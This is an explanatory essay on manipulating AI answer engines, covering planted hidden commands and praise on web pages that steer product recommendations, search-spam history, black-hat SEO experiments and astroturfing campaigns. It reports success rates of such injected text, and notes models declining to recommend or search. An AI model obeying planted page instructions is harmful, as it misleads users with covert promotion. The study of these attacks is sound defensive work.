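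The pages ranked too low for an ordinary search to find, so most of the queries named the website. The experiment therefore shows what planted text can do once an engine has retrieved it, but gives little evidence of how often engines retrieve such text. The engines also date from 2024, and Microsoft added protections to Bing after the researchers reported the problem.

In another experiment, the planted text was on a different page from the one it promoted. On Bing this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for text on the promoted page. But in 80% of the successful cases, the answer never mentioned the page containing the text. A user who checked every source named in such an answer would have found nothing wrong.

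Manipulation can also harm other publishers. When Nestaas and colleagues had four products compete, each seller had an incentive to attack regardless of what the others did, but all of them lost visibility as attacks spread. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks, so users lost a recommendation they might have found useful.

A ban on hidden instructions is both too broad and too narrow as a test of manipulation. A hospital might add a note, invisible to visitors, asking AI systems to warn readers that its dosage table is out of date. This hidden instruction makes answers more accurate and misleads nobody. An engine might still reasonably ignore it, since the engine cannot easily distinguish a helpful instruction from a self-serving one, and the hospital could put the warning where everyone can read it.

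Banning only instructions to the model is too narrow because some attacks contain no instruction. Nestaas and colleagues found that addressing the model by name and praising a product was sometimes enough. They also tested plugins, outside tools that a model can choose to use. Moderate praise in a plugin's description did not change the model's choice, but wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its rivals did. Even a page that says it sells "the best and cheapest smartphones" may win a recommendation because it matches the user's request. Matching a page to likely searches is standard advice in search optimization, and Nestaas and colleagues admit they do not know where to draw the line between optimization and manipulation.

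### Non-disclosure and scale

Under a disclosure test, influence is manipulative if the people behind a text conceal who they are or what they stand to gain. This test covers the secretly paid nurse, whose case the tests for falsehood and hidden instructions both miss. Applied strictly, it would also cover a patient who describes a faulty monitor under a pseudonym to keep a medical condition private, even though the patient conceals nothing that would change the account's value as evidence. The test works better if it covers only the facts readers need to judge the text, which is roughly how the law treats hidden advertising.

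A sponsored review can carry a clear label, but an answer engine can use the review without repeating the label, so the person reading the answer may not see the disclosure. Wen and colleagues argue that the promotion then works through the model's reasoning, where it looks like neutral advice. They add that this can let companies that hide their motives do better than companies that advertise openly. A publisher that labels its page honestly has done most of what it can, so the company that runs the engine bears some responsibility for the missing label.

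Publishing many pages is misleading when it makes one source look like several independent ones, so that repetition passes for corroboration. Large numbers make this false appearance of independence more effective. Scale alone is not deceptive, although many people who would tolerate one promotional page would object to a thousand. A public health agency may publish thousands of accurate pages under its own name, and an encyclopedia publishes millions. Manipulation also doesn't require scale, since one command planted on one page can change an AI's answer.

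### Two attempts to combine the tests

The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* notes that useful edits and attacks both change the text an engine reads, and both aim at visibility, so neither the technique nor the goal distinguishes them. The survey separates them by the four requirements mentioned earlier: accurate facts, verifiable evidence, no hidden commands and disclosure of commercial intent. A page must meet all four, and the disclosure requirement also forbids invented criticism of competitors.

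Reordering paragraphs or adding a verified source would normally meet all four requirements. A page with an invented testimonial would fail, however natural it sounded. Because a page must meet every requirement, one with hidden commands fails even if it contains no false statement, and the example of the paid nurse fails the disclosure requirement.

The list still has gaps. Its disclosure requirement covers only commercial intent, so a government that secretly paid for political articles could satisfy it. Like the causal test, the list judges one document at a time, so the manufacturer's forty pages would pass if each was accurate and named its owner. Ordinary people may also struggle to meet the verification requirement, since a patient often has no way to prove that a monitor failed at home.

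Wen and colleagues also distinguish benign from malicious actors by the constraints they accept. Benign actors clarify facts, add legitimate citations and make relevant evidence easier to find, while malicious actors may use fabricated statistics, fake endorsements or commands to the model.

The constraints in this division are truthfulness and verifiability, and it doesn't explicitly mention disclosure. The nurse's employer could therefore claim to be benign, since everything in her review is true and anyone can check it against the monitor. Yet Wen and colleagues count undisclosed commercial influence among their three main risks and note that it often works through accurate content that breaks no platform's rules, so their own argument needs disclosure as a third constraint. Sorting actors is also less precise than sorting acts, because the same company can publish a careful test one day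 and buy fake reviews the next.

### Whether intent makes the difference

Optimization and manipulation can both come from a wish to influence an answer, so intent in that sense does not distinguish them, though people sometimes say it does. A shop that publishes a real test and a shop that invents one may both want engines to recommend Monitor B, but only the second misleads anyone. A patients' group that invents a test because it believes the monitor saves lives has a good motive, but it misleads readers just as much as the second shop does.

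A better version of the claim is that influence is manipulative when it is intended to mislead. This distinguishes the two shops and excuses the nurse who misread a table. But it does not clearly cover people who do not care whether they mislead. An agency might have software write 500 product comparisons without anyone testing the products or reading the results. The agency does not intend to mislead readers, because nobody there has thought about what readers will believe.

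Several philosophers would count the agency's work as manipulation. Marcia Baron argues that aiming to get one's way while being reckless about the means is enough to make someone manipulative. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk 2021) makes carelessness the defining feature. As the encyclopedia explains Klenk's view, manipulators disregard whether their method reveals any reason for the target to do what they want. A publisher following this standard would have to ask whether its edits give people a reason to choose the product, as well as whether they work.

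Automated optimization makes the question of intent more pressing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries variations of a website and keeps whatever increases sales. It could settle on designs that people would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. The optimizer that Sourirajan and colleagues trained to pick edits for visibility could do the same with web pages. One response is that nothing without intentions can manipulate, and another is to drop intent from the definition. A third traces the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it. The third response fits web publishing best, because someone decides to run the software and publish its output.

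Intent still matters for blame and can help predict what a publisher will do next. An engine cannot observe intent, but it can sometimes check whether a cited study exists, whether a page contains hidden text, or whether two sites have the same owner.

### Writing openly for AI readers

Some authors, of whom the economist Tyler Cowen is the best known, say publicly that they write for AI systems. In *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening*, Cowen (2025) advises all writers to treat AIs as part of their audience. He says writers who think that models lack knowledge, or who dislike the models' current view of a topic, should give them something extra to read.

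In the Marginal Revolution post *Should you be writing for the AIs?* (2025), Cowen adds a more self-interested motive for writing for models. It might lead them to treat the author as important and make them more likely to pass on the author's ideas. He compares this to scholars, who tend to cite people who cite them, but says he is guessing about whether models behave similarly.

Cowen has also written material that few people may want to read. An essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025) describes his posts about unremarkable periods of his life, such as ages four to seven, which could help a future AI write his biography. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Writing For The AIs* names Cowen and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern as people who write for AI. Alexander distinguishes three aims: teaching models what the author knows, persuading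 them of the author's beliefs, and letting them model the author well enough to simulate him later. Alexander finds the idea mostly confusing and occasionally creepy.

A good argument for the practice is that models learn from whatever text is available, so when knowledgeable people stay silent, models learn about the subject from others. An author who signs the work, argues honestly and states their aim hides nothing a critic would need to know. Accurate memories are legitimate evidence for a biography, even if most human visitors find the childhood posts dull.

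Cowen's defense has to rest on honesty and openness. The weaker defense, that every page influences models anyway and so doing it on purpose cannot be wrong, would excuse hidden commands just as well. The encyclopedia's reply to a similar argument is that passengers in a crowded subway car inevitably bump into each other, but this does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to push a rival out of the door.

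Cowen's openness informs people who read his column, but probably not someone who asks a chatbot about economics. If his ideas entered the model through training, the answer may not cite him. This matters little when the model repeats a sound argument, which the user can judge without knowing its source. It matters more if flattery in his writing led the model to present him as important, because the user would then be relying on a judgment of importance that had nothing to do with his work.

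### Five cases

The tests are easiest to compare on cases with fixed details. All five below are invented.

- A scientist finds that chatbots repeat an error about cuff sizes from her laboratory's old website. She corrects the page, signs it and explains the change.
- A manufacturer publishes a list of the "best blood-pressure monitors" on its own website and puts its own product first. The specifications are accurate, but nobody compared the products.
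- An advocacy group publishes a hundred accurate articles about high blood pressure under its own name, hoping that AI systems will cite them.
- Volunteers agree to post true accounts of their experience with home monitors on the same day. The posts do not mention the agreement.
- A shop adds a hidden command to an otherwise accurate page, telling AI systems to recommend its monitor.

"Yes" means that the test would call the case manipulative.

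| Test | Scientist's correction | Firm's own list | Hundred signed articles | Accounts on an agreed day | Hidden command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Changed meaning | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden instructions | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Non-disclosure | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
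| The survey's four requirements | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Wen and colleagues' division | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Yes |
| Misleading about the evidence | No | Depends on presentation | No | Depends on who took part | Yes |

If intent to influence makes a case manipulative, then all five cases are, so this test cannot tell them apart. Under the test for changed meaning, only the scientist's correction counts as manipulative, even though it is the most clearly useful case in the table. The hidden command does not count as manipulative under either the falsehood test or the scale test. The tests from the survey and from Wen and colleagues work better, but they require verifiable evidence, so it is unclear how they apply to the volunteers' personal accounts.

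The hundred articles are not manipulative as long as each one carries the group's name, because the engine then has the information to identify them as the work of one author. If it counts them as a hundred separate sources anyway, that is the engine's error. The articles would become manipulative if the group removed its name from half of them.

The manufacturer's numbered list of the "best" products suggests that someone compared them, but nobody did. Visitors can see whose website they are on and may expect a firm to praise itself. An engine could make the list more misleading by reporting that Monitor B "came first in a 2026 comparison" without saying who made it. A page titled "Why we think our monitor is the best" would express the same preference without implying a test.

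How the organizer recruited the volunteers matters. If the organizer invited everyone in a large patients' group, the posts may give a reasonable picture of what its members experienced, even though they all appeared on one day. But if the organizer invited only people whose monitors had failed, the posts could make failures look far more common than they are, even if every post were true. An engine that examined the posts one at a time could not tell whom the organizer had invited.

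## How search engines drew the line on spam

Ordinary search engines have had to distinguish genuine support for a page from manufactured support since the late 1990s. That support was mostly links. The rules Google wrote to protect its rankings now also cover its AI answers.

### Links as votes

Google's early rankings treated a link from one website to another as a vote. Someone who links to a page has often read it and thinks others should, and the page's owner cannot easily supply other people's links. PageRank, the formula behind these rankings, gives a link more weight if it comes from a page that many others link to. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, write it as

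r(p) = α · Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N

Here r(p) is the score of page p, the sum covers every page q that links to p, ω(q) is the number of pages that q links to, and N is the number of pages on the web. Each page therefore divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The constant α, usually 0.85, sets how much of a score comes from links. The last term is a small amount that every page receives, even if no other page links to it.

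Suppose the web has only five pages. A hospital's guide to blood-pressure monitors links to a consumer magazine and a nurse's blog, and both link back to the hospital. An online shop links only to a second site its owner set up, and that site links back to the shop. The formula gives the hospital 0.29 and the magazine and the blog 0.15 each. The shop and its second site get 0.20 each, so the shop outranks the magazine even though only the shop's owner has linked to it.

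A link farm uses thousands of pages to raise the score of one target. Each new page receives a small fixed score, which the owner passes to the target by linking to it. Buying links is quicker because an established site already has a high score to pass on.

Google used the words of a link as a description of the page it led to. A "Google bomb" exploited this without requiring money or new sites. In 2003 bloggers began linking the phrase "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's official biography, and the biography became the top result for those words. Many of the bloggers may have meant it sincerely, but their links were poor evidence of what the biography was about.

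### Trust from a few chosen pages

Gyöngyi and colleagues designed TrustRank to resist link farms. It keeps PageRank's formula but reserves the fixed amount for pages a person has checked. On the five-page web it works as follows.

1. The algorithm decides which pages are worth checking by running PageRank with every link reversed, so that a page scores highly if its links lead to many others. In this small web the reversed links form the same pattern as before, so the hospital comes first, followed by the shop and its second site.
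2. An expert inspects the top pages. With time for three inspections, the expert looks at the hospital, the shop and the second site, and approves only the hospital.
3. The algorithm divides a total of 1 equally among the approved pages, which are the "seeds". If d(p) is page p's portion, the hospital has 1 and every other page has 0.
4. Each page starts with trust t(p) = d(p), and the algorithm then repeatedly applies t(p) = α · Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) · d(p).

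In the first round, the magazine and the blog each receive 0.85 × 1/2 = 0.425 from the hospital, whose own score falls to the 0.15 from the last term. In the second round, they pass their trust back, and the hospital's score rises to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.87. The scores swing less each round until they settle at the values in the third column of the table.

| Page | PageRank | TrustRank | TrustRank after a spam comment |
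|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital guide (seed) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Consumer magazine | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Nurse's blog | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Online shop | 0.20 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Shop's second site | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 |

The shop and its second site gain no trust by exchanging links, because none reaches them from outside. The last column gives the scores after the shop's owner posts a link to it in the comments on the nurse's blog. That one link puts the shop ahead of the magazine. The tiny web exaggerates the effect, since trust that enters the shop's pair of sites leaves only slowly, but the weakness is real. TrustRank relies on the assumption that good pages seldom link to bad ones, and Gyöngyi and colleagues acknowledge two common exceptions. Spammers post links on open message boards, and they build "honey pots", useful pages that attract honest links and contain hidden links to spam.

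The choice of seeds brings in further assumptions. Gyöngyi and colleagues applied TrustRank to 31 million websites from the index of AltaVista, an early search engine. The top sites in the reversed ranking included so much spam that the researchers first discarded any site missing from the major web directories. They then inspected 1,250 sites by hand and approved 178. A site had to be free of spam and have a clearly identifiable authority behind it, such as a government body, a university or a company. The method therefore assumes that such institutions link to good pages, and that their links eventually lead to most of the good pages on the web. More than 13 million of the sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them a score of zero. A careful new blog would also start at zero, the same score as an isolated link farm.

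TrustRank worked well within those limits. Gyöngyi and colleagues divided the sites into 20 groups by score, and one of the three researchers judged all the samples from these groups after watching professional spam hunters at work. The five groups with the highest TrustRank contained virtually no spam, while almost 20% of the sites in the second-highest PageRank group were spam.

*Topical TrustRank*, a 2006 follow-up to TrustRank, contrasts publishers who rise in the rankings by making high-quality pages with those who look for a shortcut. This is close to the distinction between improvement and gaming. TrustRank scores approximate that distinction using the links between pages, without examining the pages' content.

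### J.C. Penney's paid links

In February 2011, The New York Times reported that the American department store J.C. Penney had spent months at or near the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs". A search consultant working with the newspaper found 2,015 pages that linked phrases such as "evening dresses" to Penney's dress page. Many of the pages were on sites that had nothing to do with clothes.

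The newspaper took its evidence to Google, which agreed that the links broke its rules and demoted Penney by hand. The Drum's *New York Times exposes JC Penney's Google search secrets* (2011) reports that Penney was the first result for "living room furniture" at 7 p.m. on a Wednesday and the 68th by 9 p.m. The company denied having authorized the links and fired SearchDex, its search consultancy. It said it was disappointed but would keep working for a high natural position.

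In a study by the advertising network Chitika, cited by The Drum, the top search result received 34% of the traffic from Google, about twice as much as the second.

Penney's own pages contained nothing false, since the store did sell dresses. The deception was in the links, which looked like recommendations from 2,015 pages when someone had paid for them. Google did not have to prove who had paid, because it demoted the company that benefited. This approach makes enforcement easier, but a company could abuse it by buying bad links to get a competitor demoted.

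Google can also cancel a benefit without imposing a penalty. It tells site owners that its automated systems may let a site recover over months once the site follows the rules. After a link spam update, however, removing the bad links may not help, because the site has lost only the undeserved benefit those links gave it.

### What Google's rules depend on

Google now defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. So a technique can count as spam even if it deceives no user. Individual rules give different weight to the publisher's purpose, to deception and to the page's value for readers.

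| Rule | Purpose | Deception | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link spam | Decisive | Not required | Relevant to a few examples |
| Scaled content abuse | Part of the definition | Relevant to one example | Part of the definition |
| Site reputation | Decisive, but inferred from outward signs | One of the signs | One of the signs |
| Cloaking (showing search engines a different page) | Part of the definition | Part of the definition | Not considered |
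| Thin affiliation (copied product descriptions with sales links) | Not mentioned | Not required | Decisive |

Google defines link spam as creating links "primarily for the purpose of manipulating search rankings". Its examples include paying for links, exchanging too many of them, and sending someone a product in return for a post that contains one. Yet Google calls buying and selling links a normal part of the web's economy and allows it if the publisher adds a "nofollow" or "sponsored" tag to the link's code. Publishers use the tag to tell Google not to count the link as an ordinary vote for the linked page, but readers don't see it.

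The secretly paid nurse's review breaks the link rule if it links to the manufacturer without the tag. Adding the tag makes the review compliant, even though her readers still don't know that she was paid. If she praises the monitor without including a link, the rule doesn't apply. Google wrote the rule to protect a signal in its ranking system, and readers benefit only indirectly.

The rule on scaled content abuse comes closer to the causal test. Google (2024) introduced it in March 2024, together with rules on site reputation and on buying expired domains for their old rankings. It prohibits making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help users, no matter how the publisher makes them. Using generative AI to produce many pages therefore breaks the rule only if the pages add no value. A publisher may keep worthless pages online if it excludes them from Google's index.

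The manufacturer with forty accurate pages on forty websites would probably comply with this rule if each page helped someone. But Google lists "creating multiple sites with the intent of hiding the scaled nature of the content" as an example of abuse. A separate rule on "doorway" pages covers sites that target similar queries and lead visitors to intermediate pages less useful than their final destination. Neither rule directly addresses whether one company has supplied most of the evidence on a question.

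The site reputation rule addresses content that uses another site's reputation to rank, which marketers call "parasite SEO". Google generally presumes that a new page matches the quality of the rest of its domain, so an advertiser can gain by placing a page on a respected site. One of Google's examples is a medical site hosting a low-quality advertising page about the "best casinos". Third-party content breaks the rule only if the site publishes it mainly because of the site's existing ranking signals.

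Whether text breaks the rule can depend on which site publishes it. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) told site owners that moving offending content to another established site might still violate the policy, whereas moving it to a new domain with no reputation was far less likely to.

Google cannot observe why a site published something, so its reviewers look for signs of editorial control. They consider whether the page matches the rest of the site in design and quality, whether anyone takes responsibility for it, and whether near-identical copies appear elsewhere. No single sign is necessary or sufficient. Google says it would probably leave alone a coupon section that a newspaper runs with a partner, if the newspaper selects the offers, labels them as commercial and takes responsibility for them. It would probably act against an article about cannabis oil on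 a business publication's site if the article is unsigned and unlabeled, copies a marketplace's text, and is not linked from any menu.

These signs are a reasonable guide to purpose, but a well-funded advertiser can imitate most of them. It can pay for matching design and a named author more easily than a small publisher can, so the rule may catch careless commercial content more often than skilled manipulation.

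### The extension to AI answers

On May 15, 2026, Google added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to its definition of spam. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* reports that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to appear in AI Overviews or in AI Mode, its conversational form of search. Google said it made the change to clarify that the policies apply to all of Google Search. PPC Land, a marketing news site, points out that the update applied existing rules and introduced no new ones.

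The individual rules still refer mainly to search rankings, so it is unclear whether they cover some common GEO practices. PPC Land lists "inauthentic mentions" among the practices the policies already covered, but Google's spam policies contain no rule by that name. A hundred planted comments that praise a monitor without linking to it might fall under the new definition, or under the rule on spam that users post to other people's sites. Google also reserves the right to act against any spam it detects, listed or not, which does little to help publishers know in advance what is forbidden.

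The hidden command to recommend a monitor is an easier case. Google already prohibits text that visitors cannot easily see, such as white text on a white background, if a site places it there "solely to manipulate search engines." It allows text that only screen readers can access, because that text helps blind visitors.

Google still permits much of what GEO agencies sell. It allows press-release services, syndicated news, forums, affiliate links and paid articles whose purpose is to reach a publication's own readers. Its rules don't forbid adding true statistics or writing clearer headings.

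Google notifies site owners privately when it takes manual action, and no case of a penalty for manipulating AI Overviews or AI Mode has become public since May. The older penalties may not always have reached AI answers. In January 2025, Search Engine Roundtable, a trade news site, reported that AI Overviews could show sites under a manual action. Google claims the authority to act in its new wording, but there is still little evidence of how it uses that authority.

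### When publishers objected

Publishers have accused Google of using an anti-spam rule against legitimate business. In *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, Stanciuc (2026) explains that sponsored sections and affiliate reviews are ordinary sources of income for news organizations, and that a manual demotion could remove one from search almost overnight.

The European Commission opened an inquiry into Google on November 13, 2025, under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology platforms treat the businesses that depend on them. According to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for demoting media publishers’ content in search results*, the Commission was examining whether Google gave publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search results. Commissioner Teresa Ribera said the Commission wanted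 to make sure news publishers were not losing important revenue at a difficult time for the industry. Google called the investigation misguided. A company that breaches the act can be fined up to 10% of its annual worldwide turnover.

Google offered changes in May 2026 and announced a revised policy on August 28. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that, from August 30, manual actions under the rule no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the section from the rest of the site, so that it ranks independently over time. These penalties still apply outside the area, so the same page can now rank differently in Paris and New York.

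The Commission and Google describe the outcome differently. Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said it had unfairly penalized publishers. Google says it remains committed to the policy and fears that an overly broad reading of the act could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results.

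In Europe, a casino page on a newspaper's site can still lose the benefit of the newspaper's reputation, though more gradually and without a penalty, so "repeal" overstates the change. Google says that treating the page separately from the rest of the site does not itself count against the page, which should then compete with other casino pages on its merits. If the complaint against parasite SEO is that a page receives standing it has not earned, this answers it, and a mistake does less harm to an honest publisher. But a persistent manipulator also has less to fear, because if the tactic fails, the page only falls to the rank it would have had anyway.

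Publishers in the area also gained better ways to object. Google promises them quick replies to reconsideration requests, with more detailed reasons, and publishers can take disputes to an outside body. Because Google changed the policy before any ruling, the inquiry did not settle how many of the demoted sections were spam rather than honest business.

### Old tricks against new engines

Much of the spam that fooled ordinary search engines seems to fail against answer engines. Chen, Hong and colleagues tested this in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* (ACM Web Conference, 2026), using pages that had already succeeded on Google. "Black-hat" search optimization means raising a page's rank by breaking the search engine's rules.

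Chen and colleagues ran 11,800 searches on Google, some for illegal goods and some for trending topics, and used automated classifiers to find spam among the top 50 results. They kept 1,000 pairs of a query and a spam page, with 200 for each of five techniques: keyword stuffing, link farms, cloaking, redirecting visitors from a trusted site, and "semantic confusion", which mixes illicit promotion into copied legitimate text. They then put each query to nine answer engines three times and counted an attack as successful if the engine cited the spam page.

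On average, the engine did not search at all in 15.7% of the attacks. Retrieval excluded 98.2% of the remaining attacks, and the final writing stage dropped 85.2% of those still left. Out of every 1,000 attacks, 843 reached the search stage, about 15 got a spam page into the results, and about two got one cited. These rates produce the headline figure that answer engines block 99.78% of such attacks.

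That number is weaker evidence of spam detection than it seems. Chen and colleagues chose the pages because Google ranked them highly for particular words, and most of the engines rewrote the query or searched a different index. When the researchers ran the rewritten queries on Google, 98.16% of those queries no longer returned the spam page. Many honest pages would disappear too, because the sources of AI answers overlap little with ordinary search results. The study has no comparison group of honest pages, so it cannot separate resistance to spam from ordinary turnover in sources.

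ChatGPT cited none of the spam pages, but it did not search for 75.8% of the queries. In about 31% of those cases it refused on safety grounds, and in the rest it treated the query as a statement. The test used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, which are now old models, and left out Google's AI Overviews because they did not appear reliably enough. Some engines did worse than the average. In the semantic confusion attacks, the small search service Komo let 17% of the pages through retrieval and cited about a quarter of those, so roughly 4.5% of the attacks succeeded.

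In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested seven new techniques they had designed for answer engines. They built 450 websites promoting invented brands, 50 for each technique and 50 for each of two comparison groups, and asked the engines to recommend products from those sites. If technique made no difference, each group would supply about 11% of an engine's citations. Sites with paragraphs half the usual length supplied 59% of the citations in GPT Researcher and 52% in Perplexica, both open-source engines. Stuffing pages with likely rewrites of users' queries also worked well in several engines.

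These percentages compare the techniques with one another and do not measure how often an attack would work on the open web. The models from OpenAI and Google refused to open the sites. Perplexity's results are all multiples of 12.5%, which suggests they are based on as few as eight citations.

Chen and colleagues call all seven techniques "attacks", but an editor might suggest shorter paragraphs, more images, an extra level of subheadings and a question-and-answer format to help readers. Google's rules forbid none of these. Most of the seven would not count as black-hat optimization under the researchers' own definition, which requires breaking a search engine's guidelines. The sites were deceptive because the brands did not exist, and short paragraphs would have helped a real brand just as much.

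### From links to mentions

Google's experience with spam applies best to answer engines that rely on an ordinary search index. Link farms and hidden text can distort that index whether a person or a model reads the results, and the old defenses apply in both cases.

Search engines' method of discounting link spam carries over less well to the stage where an AI writes its answer. A link is an explicit record of one site's support for another, so a search engine can count links, trace them to a link farm and ignore them. A sentence that praises a monitor leaves no such record, so to discount it in the same way, an engine would have to work out who wrote it and whether anyone paid. A "sponsored" tag applies only to the link, and a language model may still read the words around it as an opinion.

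Wrongly demoting a page also hurts its publisher more in an answer engine than in a search engine, because a page that falls below the answer engine's cutoff is left out of the answer instead of moving down a list. Anyone considering whether AI companies should adopt rules like Google's would have to take that difference into account.

AI answer engines have almost the same problem with borrowed reputation. Chen and colleagues found that most answer engines preferred well-known domains, and that ChatGPT's share of links to authoritative sites was nearly 50% higher than Google's. They think this improves results but makes it more rewarding to compromise a respected site or post in its comments. The preference resembles TrustRank's reliance on its seed sites, and it has the weakness shown by the comment under the nurse's blog. A company that cannot earn trust for its own site can try to place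 its text on a trusted one, including through paid forum posts.

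## Hidden sponsors, fake grassroots and the duty to disclose

Astroturfing is a coordinated campaign that hides its sponsor and appears to come from many unconnected people. For example, a manufacturer might pay for a hundred forum posts praising its blood-pressure monitor and make them look like the work of a hundred satisfied customers. The word comes from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, because such a campaign imitates a grassroots movement.

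*Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) classifies astroturfing as disinformation even when its content is accurate, because it gives a false impression of independent popular support.

A genuine grassroots movement starts with one or more ordinary people and grows as they persuade others. Its members also coordinate, by agreeing on demands or sending legislators the same letter. Public relations is paid work to improve the public's view of a client, and lobbying is paid work to influence officials for a client. Neither requires pretense, since a press release can name the manufacturer that paid for it and a lobbyist can tell a health minister who is paying. A lobbyist who has the manufacturer's staff write to the minister posing as worried patients is astroturfing.

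Outside funding alone does not make a campaign astroturfing. Keller and colleagues note that established organizations sometimes help real movements organize, and that sincere believers sometimes join astroturfing campaigns. If a patients' charity announces a grant from a manufacturer and its members then write what they think, the movement is genuine. It becomes astroturfing if the manufacturer drafts the letters and the charity conceals the grant, even if some of the people who sign believe everything in them.

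### Two campaigns with known authors

Researchers who study hidden campaigns usually have to guess which accounts are involved. Court records from South Korea and leaked emails from China let researchers start with accounts whose operators were known.

South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) used Twitter in 2012 to support Park Geun-hye, the conservative candidate who won that year's presidential election. Less than ten days before the vote, an opposition politician found an NIS agent in an office used for the campaign. The agent locked herself in for more than 40 hours and deleted files, but prosecutors recovered a list of accounts, part of which became public in court. Keller and colleagues searched a sample of one in ten tweets for these accounts and found 702, which had sent about 195,000 of the sampled tweets.

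The NIS accounts were busiest during the working day, while other Korean users posted more in the evenings and at weekends. Activity on the NIS accounts dropped suddenly after the discovery, just as ordinary users were becoming more active before the election. Of about 100,000 tweets that were not retweets, some 45,000 appeared on more than one NIS account, often in the same second.

Keller and colleagues attribute these traces to the agents' working conditions. The agents had to report how many tweets they had sent and how many followers they had gained, but their supervisors do not seem to have rewarded believable personas. Pasting one message into many accounts was the easiest way to produce good numbers. Volunteers in a real movement are more likely to use their own words and join at different times. The researchers used the same patterns to find more than 800 other suspect accounts.

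The campaign had limited impact on political discussion by common measures of influence on Twitter. Many of its tweets circulated mainly among the agents' own accounts. These measures cannot show whether anyone changed their vote, and they would be a poor guide to influence on an answer engine, because it can retrieve a post that no real person has shared.

The Chinese government's campaign was larger and less argumentative than most observers had thought. Journalists and scholars believed that the "50-cent party", commentators rumored to earn half a yuan per post, spent their time attacking the government's critics. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) checked this against emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of fewer than half a million people. The emails, which an anonymous blogger released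 in 2014, contained 43,757 posts that workers had reported as completed assignments. There was no sign that anyone was paid half a yuan per post, and more than 200 government agencies had contributed 99.3% of the posts.

About 80% of the posts were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Another 14% offered praise or suggestions on uncontroversial subjects, and almost none argued with anyone. Many came in bursts. Just after riots in Xinjiang in 2013, the district reported creating hundreds of posts on subjects such as local economic development. King and colleagues infer that the posts were meant to distract people from events that might lead to protests, though they could not measure whether the posts succeeded.

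Ordinary users who tried to spot these commentators looked for the wrong signs. In a sample of 128 posts by people accused of belonging to the 50-cent party, 65% were arguments about politics or taunts of foreign countries, and only 5% were cheerleading.

The study's best-known figure, 448 million fabricated posts a year, comes from scaling up the Zhanggong archive.

1. The archive contained 30,215 posts from one year. King and colleagues found 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that seemed to exist only for such work, and 202 of them were in the archive. They therefore multiplied the posts by 1,031/202, which gives 154,216 for the district, or 0.531 per internet user.
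2. They applied this rate to the surrounding province of Jiangxi. Using rates of internet use in cities and the countryside, they estimated about 20 million users and therefore 10.65 million posts.
3. They divided those posts by a lower count of the province's users, 14.68 million, to get 0.7255 posts per user. Multiplying by China's 617.58 million users gave 448 million.

The number of users changes between the second and third steps, which raises the result considerably. If both steps used the same number, the rate would stay at 0.531 and the national total would be about 328 million. Both totals depend on the assumption that the rest of China produces such posts at the same rate as one district.

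Many of the commentators posted as themselves. Of 498 Weibo accounts known from the leak, 59% appeared to belong to real people, with posts about children and sports teams alongside the assigned ones. Readers could see who wrote a post but not that a government office had ordered it.

### Facebook's "coordinated inauthentic behavior"

Facebook needed a rule against deceptive campaigns that its staff could enforce. In 2018 it popularized the term "coordinated inauthentic behavior" for groups of pages or people that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. Because the rule concerns behavior, Facebook can remove a network whose posts are all true, without deciding which side of a political dispute is right.

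The legal scholar Evelyn Douek objected in Slate in 2020 that neither "coordinated" nor "inauthentic" had a clear meaning. Both are matters of degree, and Facebook had not said how much of each it required. That June, teenagers on TikTok and fans of Korean pop music reserved places at a Trump rally in Tulsa with no intention of attending. They coordinated and misled the organizers, yet many people who enjoyed the prank would have condemned a foreign government for doing the same. Without a published threshold, outsiders cannot check whether a company treats similar networks alike.

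Sincere people also take part in disinformation campaigns, repeating the messages and adding their own, as Kate Starbird, Ahmer Arif and Tom Wilson describe in *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (2019). Their cases include Russian accounts that posed as American activists on both sides of arguments about Black Lives Matter, and a campaign against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organization. A rule against coordinated fakes can cover the hired operators, but it does not cover someone who believes the message and doesn't know that an organized campaign is behind it.

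Facebook later made fake accounts central to its definition. This makes the rule easier to apply, but the rule would miss a Chinese official who posts government material under his own name. In 2021 the company announced a separate approach to harmful networks of mostly real accounts, and first used it against accounts linked to Querdenken, a German movement opposed to pandemic restrictions. Facebook justified that action by the harm the network did, since its members were not pretending to be other people.

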